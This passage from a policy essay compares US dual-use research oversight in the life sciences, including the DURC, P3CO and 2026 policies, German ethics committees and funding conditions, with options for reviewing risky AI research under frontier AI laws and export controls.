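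This complaint should be treated with a little caution, because people who don't want rules may find it more respectable to say the rules are unclear. The survey offers a rough check. If strictness were the main problem, administrators should have found the select agent regulations, which can send violators to prison, much harder to run than the other two systems. Academic respondents rated the difficulty of the select agent regulations at 3.10, compared with 2.96 for DURC and 3.23 for P3CO, which had no list and depended on predictions about a pathogen. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that the strictest rules were much harder to administer than the others. The strictest rules also had the best financial support.

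Strictness also matters to the scientists affected. A precise explanation would be little comfort to a tuberculosis researcher whose grant NIH has suspended. Under the DURC policies, flagged projects usually went ahead, and vagueness seems to have caused most of the trouble. Since 2025, researchers have faced both vague rules and severe consequences, and it is hard to say which they resent more.

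### Does resentment stop people from reporting?

DURC review depended on investigators to refer their own projects. An investigator who thinks the process is pointless might describe a project so that it falls outside the rules, or not look hard for problems. Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this happens with laboratory rules in general. High-status scientists often resist safety requirements, and researchers may disregard policies that seem badly designed or don't fit the way they work.

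Better evidence supports a more mundane explanation, that scientists don't think about misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, published in 2014, made this point about the DURC policy. If few scientists are aware that others could misuse their work, a system that relies on them to notice will find few cases.

The survey by Greene and colleagues supports this. Of the scientists who answered about the release of dangerous information, 93% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. But postdocs, students and staff most often answered that they had never or almost never done so. Only 7% had received any training on the subject. Most participants thought that career pressures either discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference. The participants don't sound hostile to review, although one worried about science disappearing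 into "mazes of senseless bureaucracy".

Resentment may still matter for the few projects that are actually dangerous, because their investigators have the most to lose from reporting them. A survey of scientists who mostly work with harmless organisms would not reveal this. Vague rules make the problem worse, since an investigator who wants to avoid review can choose the narrower reading in good conscience. The participant who guessed that the 2024 policy was only about infecting humans reached a convenient interpretation even without wanting to avoid review.

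### Would AI researchers put up with it?

AI researchers have given similar answers about their own field. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran between April and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 256 participants, only 48 completed it, and most of the others stopped after the questions about their background.

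Among those 48, 77% thought that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, which 22.7% mentioned, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. One unsympathetic respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Still, people who finish a survey about misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so these figures may well overstate how much the field thinks about misuse and guards against it.

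Kaffee and colleagues also cite a larger survey of the field from the same year, in which 59% agreed that it is unethical to build systems that people can easily misuse. That doesn't show they would let a committee hold up their work. Still, only 37.5% of the 48 respondents to the smaller survey were positive about their institutions' help in preventing misuse, which suggests that some would welcome more advice.

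Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions, which conferences could add to the ethics forms that authors already fill in. Four are about whether anyone could use the work for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people. The other four cover the intended use, the institution's resources, ethics training and approval by an ethics board. Answering all eight takes little time, so the checklist avoids most of the complaints that biologists made.

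As a way to choose projects for review, however, it has the same fault as the criteria that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted from biology. The hypothetical system for translating hospital letters could also translate intercepted ones, so its developers would have to answer yes to the question about surveillance. Greene and colleagues recommend a quick check for life scientists that covers a wide range of work but is easy for most projects to pass. Their example is the Dutch government's "Dual-Use Quickscan", a public checklist for biologists.

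The time review takes depends heavily on how many projects go to a committee. Suppose a university has 1,000 AI projects a year and each team spends 20 minutes on a checklist, or about 333 hours in all. A committee then spends five hours on each project the checklist flags and takes a month to decide. If the checklist flags 2% of projects, the committee needs 100 hours and 20 teams wait. If it flags half, the committee needs 2,500 hours and 500 teams wait, even though the checklist takes no longer to fill out.

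A month is also optimistic by the standards of biology, where the DURC process could take about five months before flagged work began. Biologists often wait months for a grant anyway, so some of the review could happen during that time. An AI researcher who already has the computers can start work the day they have the idea and post the paper online within days of finishing it. A five-month review would delay that work, and a rival elsewhere could publish the same result in the meantime. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to answer no to every question on the form.

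If the biologists' ratings are any guide, AI researchers should also find review less burdensome at the design stage. But Kaffee and colleagues point out that researchers can often identify harms more clearly once they have built something. AI reviewers would have to choose between asking about harms early, when answering takes little effort but involves some guesswork, and asking late, when researchers are ready to publish and least willing to stop.

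Many security researchers who find a flaw in a piece of software already delay publication by about 90 days so that its maker can fix it. They know what the wait is for and when it will end, and they still get the credit. The researchers behind the hypothetical hacking system might agree to something similar, because software makers could use the time to repair the flaws it had found. With the cheap technique for adapting models, nobody would know what to repair during a delay, so the researchers would be waiting only for a decision that the reviewers have no good way to make.

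## Whether review boards and public legitimacy carry over

Researchers accept delays more readily when they respect the reviewers who impose them. Supporters of DURC-style review for AI can fairly point out that biology had useful institutions in place before 2012. Universities already had safety committees and staff who knew how to run them, and federal agencies could add new duties to the terms of their grants. An AI version would have to borrow these institutions or build its own.

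### What biology already had

NIH calls three kinds of committee the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight in biomedical research. Biosafety committees review work with hazardous or genetically altered material, institutional review boards protect people who take part in studies, and animal care committees protect laboratory animals. Most biologists who went through DURC review had already filled in forms for at least one of these committees. The 2014 policy also let a university assign DURC review to its biosafety committee, so some universities started with reviewers who had worked together for years.

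| Part | What it contributed in biology | What AI review would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee at each institution | Regular meetings of people who know the local laboratories | The members |
| Trained staff | Someone to explain the rules, chase missing forms and check on projects | Their training |
| Named contact | One person whom both researchers and funders can ask | Very little |
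| Funders' terms | A duty to take part, with money at stake | A great deal, since they bind only those who take grants |
| Public advisory board | A place to argue about the rules in the open | The members |

The named contact is the easiest part of the system to copy. Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government expects this person to answer questions inside the institution, deal with the funding agency, and certify that every application for federal money is accurate. Any university or AI company could appoint someone to do the same for AI research.

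The advisory board's procedures would need little change either, because its procedures for conflicts of interest and public access aren't specific to biology. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), members must disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts of interest, and leave the meeting if a discussion affects their interests. The board broadcast that meeting online and took public comments.

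Staff and committee members are harder to replace. In the 2024 survey of biosafety professionals, institutions with more of these staff were much more likely to review projects that the DURC policy didn't cover, so a committee without them probably achieves little. A biosafety officer can check whether a laboratory's safety cabinets work, but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether the invented hacking system would help criminals. AI review could therefore adopt biology's forms, deadlines and conflict-of-interest rules, but it would have to find people outside biosafety who can judge the risks of AI research.

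### What makes a review legitimate

A review body has legitimacy if people accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision. For example, a scientist may think a committee is wrong about a paper but still delay publication because the committee's members seem competent and fair. A body without legitimacy has to rely on punishment, which works badly when researchers report their own projects.

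Legitimacy can come from the reviewers' expertise, their independence, their openness about what they decide and why, the consent of the people they review, and public trust. Public trust depends partly on the other four, but a scandal elsewhere can damage it even if the reviewers have done nothing wrong.

The US system did best on scientific expertise. NSABB concluded that the group that did P3CO reviews for the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have the right expertise. But the board found that P3CO gave too small a role to investigators and their institutions, who knew the most about the experiments. DURC review avoided that mistake by starting in the laboratory. Both kinds of review lacked enough knowledge about attackers, some of which was classified.

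Independence was weaker. As Keim, then NSABB's acting chair, told the Senate in 2012, funding agencies have a conflict of interest. An official who has picked a project as promising has a reason to doubt that it is dangerous. P3CO moved review up to the department but still relied on agencies to refer projects. At the 2023 meeting, Kenneth Wickiser of Columbia University told the board that a national body should evaluate gain-of-function experiments.

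University committees had a milder form of the same problem. A large grant pays the salaries of the reviewers' colleagues and helps fund the university. Conflict rules can remove a reviewer who works on the project, but all the remaining reviewers still work for the institution that would receive the grant.

In the other half of its fifth finding, NSABB said that P3CO review needed more transparency "to engender public trust". It recommended more openness at the federal and local levels, including a published summary of the reasons for funding decisions. Secrecy had a purpose, since the board also credited the process with protecting personal and commercial information and letting reviewers speak freely. But HHS could have explained that it approved a project because, say, the team had agreed to use a weakened virus, without naming the scientists or describing the method.

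Local committees have since become more open. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported that NIH now requires hundreds of biosafety committees to publish their meeting minutes. Outsiders can use the minutes to see whether a committee ever asks for changes.

Scientists' willingness to accept oversight has varied with how officials treated them. OSTP asked for comments on the 2014 policy and changed parts of it in response, and NIH held six regional listening sessions before it drafted its new biosafety rules in 2026. Scientists were less receptive to the policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in facilities and training to do such research safely.

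Scientists' consent is an imperfect test of a review committee, since they might be happiest with one that approved everything, but a system that relies on self-reporting can't work without it.

### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Public trust suffered most from a case that the DURC list didn't cover. Before the pandemic, NIH money helped pay for coronavirus experiments at a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19. At the time, the US government had a moratorium on funding some gain-of-function research, and an NIH committee advised on which proposals fell under it.

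U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the committee's internal discussions. Fauci and Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed the NIH money to Wuhan, each told Congress that the experiments did not meet the agency's definition of research covered by the moratorium. Tests later showed that some of the hybrid viruses were more infectious and more harmful in mice with some human genes, and critics called the testimony false.

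U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, acknowledges that nobody has proved either that the virus escaped from a laboratory or that it spread naturally from animals. The mouse results don't show that the committee judged badly, because it had to predict what the experiments would produce. The bigger problem was that the agency that paid for the work also decided whether its own moratorium applied. The public learned the details from emails instead of a published explanation, and much of the argument was about whether officials had lied. If an independent body had made the decision and given its reasons, critics could have argued with those reasons instead.

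The dispute over Wuhan also damaged trust in rules that had nothing to do with it. Few voters or politicians distinguish between a moratorium, P3CO review and DURC review, and the government eventually replaced the two review policies together. The dispute probably did more to end the DURC policies than any evidence about how well they worked. Similarly, if a company's safety team approved an AI model that then caused a disaster, the public might well lose faith in every committee that reviews AI, including those that had never seen the model.

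### The single review body

The 2026 policy tries to fix some of these problems with an independent third-party review body. A single body will serve all federal agencies, as FASEB's *Washington Update* explains. It will review research that an agency is considering funding and that could lead to one of the seven dangerous outcomes.

The investigator and the institutional review entity first write a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to prevent dangerous gain-of-function research. The funding agency passes these to the review body, which can ask for more information. The review body aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, "to the extent practicable", and the agency then decides whether to fund the project. In an emergency, or if the work is critical to national security, agency heads can request a review within 30 days.

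The U.S. Government wants the body to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields. The body must give intelligence and defence agencies a chance to share what they know, which could help with the long-standing lack of knowledge about attackers. It must also supply its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

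This improves on P3CO, but the body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can be members, and the policy doesn't explicitly bar officials of the agencies whose projects are under review. Projects also still reach it mainly through the agencies. Nextgov quotes Bhattacharya, the NIH director, as saying that funders will be held accountable along with researchers and institutions. That will depend on whether the body is willing to tell an agency that it failed to refer a dangerous project.

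The annual report may also fall short of what NSABB asked for. The board wanted the public to see what determined a decision, but the policy only requires a report on the recommendations. The body could comply by publishing just the number of projects it supported and opposed. The report must also leave out anything that might compromise security, confidential business information or intellectual property.

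Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to establish the body. By early December there appeared to be no public report that they had, although they could have done so without announcing it. Scientists whose work NIH has suspended have to wait at least until the body exists.

The body could also start with a backlog. If all 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 reached it at once, it would have to finish reviewing about three a week to meet its 90-day target. A single body should make more consistent decisions than dozens of separate ones, but any backlog would delay every project that needs its review.

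HHS calls the new framework "transparent" and "accountable", and in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) the director presents it as keeping a promise of strong and transparent oversight. There is no good evidence yet for or against these claims. The body's first annual report will be better evidence of whether they are true, particularly if it explains a decision that an agency or a prominent scientist disliked.

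### Who would sit on an AI committee?

The members of institutional review entities understand the life sciences and work at institutions that do biology. Under the 2026 policy, all five required members must have expertise in the subject. A university could assemble an equivalent committee for its own AI research. Many computer science departments could find five people able to understand the three invented papers, though they would be as unsure as anyone else about the one on cheap adaptation.

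Outside review would be much harder for the most capable models, which companies build. Virologists at one university can usually review a project at another because they read the same journals and use similar methods, but frontier AI developers keep many of their methods secret. If a company expected the model it was about to train to be far better at finding security flaws, outside experts would struggle to check that prediction without knowing how the company planned to train it and how its earlier models had performed.

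The people with that knowledge mostly work for the company, and many may own shares in it. Barring everyone with a financial interest would therefore exclude many of the best-informed reviewers. Exempting employees from the rule would make the committee resemble the NIH panel that interpreted the moratorium, whose members were competent but worked for an organisation with a stake in the answer. Some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is one way to get both knowledge and independence.

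Secrecy would also make it harder to copy biology's rules on openness. In biology, an exemption for confidential business information removes only a few details from a public report, because most projects come from universities that intend to publish. If an AI review body had the same exemption, a company could argue that it covered the model's abilities, the training method and the test results, leaving little to report. An AI policy would have to specify facts that reviewers must publish even if the company objects, such as whether they asked for changes and whether the company made them.

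AI has the advantage of having few frontier developers, so a single expert body could get to know all of them. The 2026 policy intends a similar arrangement for the riskiest biology. Local committees make more sense for universities, which have far more AI projects, most of them harmless. DURC review relied mainly on local committees, so it is a better model for academic AI research than for frontier developers.

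### Germany's committees for every field

Germany has already extended this kind of review beyond biology. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), a major funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises politicians, had made a competing proposal for a national law on dual-use research of concern, according to *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018). Salloch argues that scientists' self-governance is not enough to protect the public from biological threats.

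The committees' remit covers research in any field if someone could misuse the results to harm people's life, health, dignity, freedom or property, the environment, or peaceful coexistence. As in the United States, the research is "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. The *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for the committees from the Joint Committee of DFG and Leopoldina, mentions computing among the fields with a long history of such concerns. It also includes law and the social sciences, because research on persuasion could make a disinformation campaign more effective.

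The Joint Committee, which supports the local committees, has surveyed them four times. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, give the results:

| What they counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Committees or similar bodies, September 2024 | at least 122 |
| Institutions these bodies advise | more than 300 |
| Cases discussed, 2016 to 2023 | at least 124 |
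| Cases in which a committee advised against the whole project | 9 |
| Cases discussed in 2022 and 2023 | at least 30 |
| Cases from those two years in biology | 7 |
| In engineering | 6 |
| In computer science | 2 |
| In a field that respondents did not name | 15 |

The Joint Committee still counted just over 120 committees at the end of 2025, so Germany has probably set up most of those it will have. It has shown that universities can create committees for all fields without a new law. Small institutions can share one, as 15 universities in Bavaria do, which would ease the worry that smaller American universities lack their own specialists. The German procedure usually takes between a week and three months, while DURC review could take five months.

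But the committees have had little practice with AI. All 30 cases reported from 2022 and 2023 came from just 11 committees, and the survey reached institutions with about half of the committees. If the other half were equally busy, there were about 62 cases in two years, or one per committee every four years. If computer science was as common among all cases as among those with a known field, a typical committee would see a computing case about once in 30 years. Even if all 15 cases with no named field concerned computing, it would see one every seven years, and some of those would not involve AI.

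These figures are rough and end in 2023, when generative AI was still new to most universities, so the caseload may have grown since. But a committee that sees AI cases so rarely can't easily learn to judge them well, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that committees often lose expertise when their members change.

Many researchers may not know that the committees exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, contact persons rated their committee's visibility within the institution below 50 on average, and a quarter rated it below 30. Members are short of time, and universities rarely pay for staff to help them. So Germany copied the committees and named contacts more successfully than the trained staff.

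Expertise is also uneven. At about a third of the institutions, the review is done by an ethics committee that also handles matters such as medical research on people. These committees' application forms still focus mainly on the welfare of test subjects, but a project to build a hacking system may not involve test subjects. The University of Mannheim sensibly adds two members with relevant expertise whenever its ethics committee considers a security-relevant case. At national level, the Joint Committee's members in 2024 included a specialist in machine learning theory.

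Another difficulty is that the committees' objections in these cases depended on who the partners were, not on what a stranger could do with the published results. In 2022 and 2023, committees advised against two projects entirely, one because it looked like arms cooperation and the other because the Chinese partners worked with their country's military. One committee also advised against part of a project to develop simulation software because a partner company had military ties. These may have been good decisions, but AI committees might also come to focus on partners, because looking up a partner is easier than predicting misuse. They would then have little to say about a dangerous project by a respectable team that planned to put its code online.

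The committees did consider results in some biology cases. For example, they told researchers working with potential pandemic pathogens to bring risky findings back for another assessment before publishing them. An AI committee could set the same condition for the hacking project and assess the finished system before the team released it.

The German guide's questions also suit AI better than the restated biological effects do. Reviewers using it consider whether a project increases the risk or leaves it unchanged, for instance because others have already published comparable results. They would let the hospital translation system through on that basis. The guide also explains "directly", which the US definition left open. Misuse is direct if it needs no further significant steps, and reviewers should consider the skills, equipment, other resources and time that someone would need. A committee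 could at least use this to discuss the adaptation technique. If a criminal could use it to build something harmful in a weekend on an ordinary computer, the misuse would be fairly direct.

The guide sets no "red lines" and leaves final responsibility with the researchers. This approach fits a country whose constitution protects academic freedom, and it probably makes scientists more willing to accept review, since they are getting advice from colleagues. They also benefit because publishers and funders increasingly ask for an ethics opinion. But researchers can ignore the advice if they are determined to go ahead, and they may not receive any unless they ask.

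German companies are largely outside this arrangement. By September 2024, 158 organisations had given the Joint Committee a contact for security-relevant research, and only one of them was an industry association.

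## Research that the government does not fund

Companies were largely outside DURC review in the United States too, because the DURC policies were conditions on federal research money rather than laws. Anyone who did not take the money could ignore them. When the U.S. Government asked for comments on its policy for institutions in 2013, it explained that funding agencies would make compliance a term of their awards. Institutions then had to certify that they complied when they applied for money, for example by signing the front page of a grant application.

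### Whom the condition reached

The 2012 policy covered only research that the U.S. Government funded or conducted, while the 2014 policy also covered a funded institution's other work with the 15 listed agents. The table applies the rules in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) to six invented cases, each involving a listed agent:

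| Who does the work | Federal life-sciences money | Did the policy apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American university | For this project | Yes |
| American university | Only for other projects | Yes |
| American company | One small grant, for plant research | Yes |
| American company | None | No |
| Foreign laboratory | For this project | Yes |
| Foreign laboratory | Only for projects without a listed agent | No |

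In the second case, the university had to notify NIH, which passed the matter to a suitable agency. That agency had to approve the risk mitigation plan even though it wasn't funding the project. It could insist on this because the university could lose federal money for other life-sciences research if it broke the rules.

The company with the plant grant, by contrast, could leave the system by giving up the grant, which might have been cheaper than the review if the grant was small. So how strongly the policy bound an institution depended on how much it needed federal money, which has little to do with how dangerous its research is.

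A company that received no federal money was exempt from DURC review but still had to follow the select agent regulations, which apply to everyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the organisations registered under those regulations in 2021 included 187 with high-containment laboratories and eight with maximum-containment laboratories, some of them commercial. A company that worked with anthrax therefore had to secure it but did not have to consider how others might misuse its results.

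Nobody knows how much this gap mattered. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert who worked at the White House from 2016 to 2018 and helped shape the P3CO rules, wrote that the risks "do not disappear merely because no government funds are involved". But according to Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), he wasn't sure whether companies did this kind of work.

*Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* criticizes the exclusion of nearly all private work more strongly, calling it an "increasingly large loophole". Its example is an illegal biotech company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens without proper safety measures until officials found it by chance. The case is good evidence that the government doesn't know what every private laboratory is doing, but weaker evidence for extending DURC review. That review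 depends on researchers to report their own projects, which a company already hiding from the authorities was very unlikely to do.

### Ten years of trying to close the gap

According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board, which advises the government, had written its advice on gain-of-function research that could create a pandemic pathogen mainly to guide federal funding decisions. But it thought it inconsistent to oversee such dangerous work only when the government paid for it. It recommended that the government "consider ways" to oversee all of this research in the United States or by American companies, including at their foreign sites. One member of the public pointed out that this left out foreign companies operating in the United States.

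Epstein, who was coordinating the government's response, told the board that only some of its recommendations would translate easily into policy. This recommendation did not, and the P3CO rules that followed in 2017 applied to funding decisions.

In January 2023 NSABB made its 2016 recommendation again, in firmer language. Its twelfth finding was that the risks of DURC and of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens justified oversight "regardless of the funding source". It recommended action to "promote and ensure" equivalent oversight of all such research in the United States, and of research abroad that the government supports. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, reminded the board that nobody had implemented the 2016 version. Inglesby also wanted the rules to cover privately funded research.

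Three months after the 2024 policy was released, Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, still listed the oversight of privately funded research as an option for Congress. Kuiken also described a bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. But that board was meant to control federal funding, so the bill would have relied on the same means of control as existing policy.

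The White House order of May 2025 came closest to a plan for such research. It gave officials until November 1, 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research without federal funding. If they lacked the legal powers, they were to propose legislation by the same date. The Congressional Research Service said that earlier policies had not covered research without federal funds, which is right about companies with no federal money but a little too broad given the 2014 rule on universities' private projects.

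The 2026 policy, published almost nine months after the deadline, addresses research that the government does not fund in a footnote. According to the U.S. Government, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research and all American funding of it. An interagency working group will explore what to do about privately funded work. This is close to the board's position in 2016.

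The delay has a legal explanation. An agency can set its own conditions for funding, but it usually needs an act of Congress to regulate people who don't seek that funding. The same problem has come up in screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has a workable screening system for federally funded science, and that Congress could use existing text to extend it to everyone.

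Other countries have passed such laws. Canada's rules for work with pathogens and toxins apply to every institution, whoever funds it. Controversial work can still happen under such rules, as when researchers in Canada reconstructed horsepox with private money. But the rules show that a government can oversee private laboratories that it doesn't fund.

### Harsher penalties for the same people

Breaking the 2014 policy could already cost an institution its current grants and its chance of new ones. The 2026 policy adds several things:

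- Investigators, their employers and their institutions can lose access to federal life-sciences funds for up to five years.
- An agency may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the employer.
- Investigators who find that their work may be dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
- Anyone who accepts an award must agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

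The last of these uses a term from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. If a university hides dangerous work while collecting grants, the clause makes it easier to argue that the university obtained the money by fraud. The act lets the government recover three times its losses and lets private citizens sue on its behalf.

These are serious threats to a university. One that receives $200 million a year in federal life-sciences funds would lose $1 billion over a five-year exclusion. For the same experiment, a small company with a single grant of $300,000 a year would lose $1.5 million, and a company with no grants would lose nothing, however long the exclusion.

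The policy strongly encourages organisations without federal funds to adopt equivalent procedures. Its one warning to them is that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". Contracts matter because a company that never applies for research grants may still hope to sell the government a vaccine. But the warning is vague, and it means little to a company whose customers are all private.

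The new rules are weaker than the old ones in one respect. Under the 2014 policy, a funded university could not begin a privately paid DURC project on a listed agent without an approved risk mitigation plan. Under the 2026 policy, the university must look for dangerous work in all its life-sciences research, have procedures for "addressing" it, and report any privately funded cases to its main funding agency once a year. But the policy only "strongly" encourages the university to develop plans to prevent and stop that work. Agencies may make this a requirement in their guidance. Under the policy as written, the government refuses to pay for the most dangerous experiments but doesn't clearly forbid a funded university to do them with someone else's money.

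### Who builds AI, and who pays for it

A funding condition would miss most of the leading AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index* attributes 60% of the notable models of 2023 to industry, nearly 90% of those of 2024 and more than 90% of those of 2025. A model counts as notable if researchers have picked it out, for instance because it advanced the state of the art. In December 2026, the strongest models available to the public all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

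However, models are only part of AI research. The 2025 edition of the *AI Index* also found that universities were the leading source of the most highly cited papers. Federal grants reach many of the people who write them. The National Science Foundation supports university groups across the country, including a network of AI institutes. In July 2025, it and its partners announced another $100 million for the institutes. NIH and the defence and energy departments also fund AI research.

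If the government copied the 2014 rule for AI, a university with any federal AI grant would have to review all its AI projects that met the criteria, whoever paid for them. The rule would cover the three invented papers if academics had written them. It would be particularly useful for the cheap technique for adapting models, since university researchers do a lot of work like that and usually publish it. The rule would not cover the same technique if a company without such grants developed it.

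The government also buys from AI companies. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could make research review a condition of such contracts, an approach hinted at in the 2026 biology policy. But a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to turn down a contract of that size, and a new company may not have one. To be sure that review covers these developers, governments need powers that don't depend on paying them.

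### Powers over companies that take no grants

Several such powers now exist, though they mostly concern finished models:

| Lever | Status in December 2026 | Research | Publication of methods | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | No review of projects | No | Large developers assess the risks and report them | Developers publish a report |
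| New York's frontier AI law | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No review of projects | No | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Mostly exempt | No | Mostly exempt | Yes |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No | No | No | Government access up to 30 days before |
| US export controls | Used against a developer in June 2026 | Sometimes | Mostly exempt | Sometimes | Yes |

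California's law applies to developers because of the models they train, regardless of who funded them. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. This last duty is the most interesting for a comparison with DURC because it applies to unreleased models. If a large developer used the invented hacking system internally, and the system ran on a frontier model, the state might learn of it.

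But California cannot refuse permission under this law. A company complies if it describes its risks honestly and follows its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A DURC committee could at least block a project until it had an acceptable plan.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring the two closer together. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was dropped, so New York's law is also mainly about disclosure. Congress could still override both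 laws.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to withdraw a model.

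The Act is much less useful for reviewing research. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also mostly doesn't cover purely internal use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a developer who plans to sell the model in Europe should start managing the risks then. A company that never sells the model there has no such duty.

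U.S. federal policy has been less orderly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

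This was the most forceful intervention, and it didn't depend on a grant. It is also the hardest to assess, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information (November 2026). A biologist could at least read the seven effects before planning an experiment. An AI developer can't easily plan around a standard that the government won't publish, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

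Export controls also fit dual-use research badly. They can apply inside a laboratory, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee may count as an export. But US export rules generally exempt information that anyone can read and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. They can therefore stop a company from selling access to a secret model, but they probably could not stop researchers from putting the hacking paper online. Most of the work that DURC review covered was also intended for publication.

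Existing AI laws apply to a handful of large developers, mostly when they release a model, whereas a DURC-style funding condition would apply to thousands of academics from the moment they planned a project. Neither would cover a small company that adapts a freely available model, does no federally funded work and publishes its methods. A law could close that gap by requiring everyone who does a certain kind of AI research to submit to review, as Canada does for pathogens, but it would first need a workable definition of that research.

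### Work abroad and models that anyone can download

Even a law that covered everyone in the United States would not apply abroad. In biology, the government had some influence abroad because it paid for research there and could attach conditions. The 2026 policy gives up part of that influence by prohibiting federal funds for life-sciences research in countries of concern, such as China. There is a case for the ban, because American officials could rarely check how laboratories there behaved. But without funding, the officials have no conditions to enforce, and the laboratories may continue the same work with other money.

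AI research is easier to continue elsewhere, because a foreign team can often start from a paper and a downloaded model. The best downloadable models are not far behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

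The EU's duties apply to foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, and releasing the most capable models for free doesn't exempt their developers. The Commission could order a Chinese company to withdraw such a model, but people would keep the copies they already had.

National review of the most capable models can therefore delay the spread of an ability more reliably than prevent it. Suppose American officials stop a company from releasing a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, a downloadable model will match it in about half a year. That is long enough for two of the 90-day waits that security researchers already use, so software makers could fix many of the flaws if the company shared what the model had found. The delay would achieve much less if no one used it to fix flaws.

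These estimates compare models that companies have already released. Developers of downloadable models learn from the leaders' papers and products, and some train their own models on the leaders' output. If review kept more of this material from them, the gap might grow, and a national rule would provide more time than today's figures suggest.

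## Review designed for AI, tested against the same weaknesses

Biologists usually propose a project before carrying it out, so a DURC committee could read the plan before anything dangerous existed. AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. The model can then cause harm even if only the developer's own staff are using it. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people will copy them and nobody can recall them. Rules for AI therefore have to specify when reviewers examine the work as well as what they look for.

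### When reviewers could act

| Point of review | What reviewers can know | What the developer can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant or project plan | The aim, and a guess at the results | Almost everything |
| Training | What partly trained versions can do | The data, the training method, and whether to continue |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work, and whether the company would notice trouble | Who uses the model, for what, and with what monitoring |
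| Paper | The method and the results | How much to publish, and when |
| Release | How the finished model does on tests | Safeguards and access, until the weights are public |

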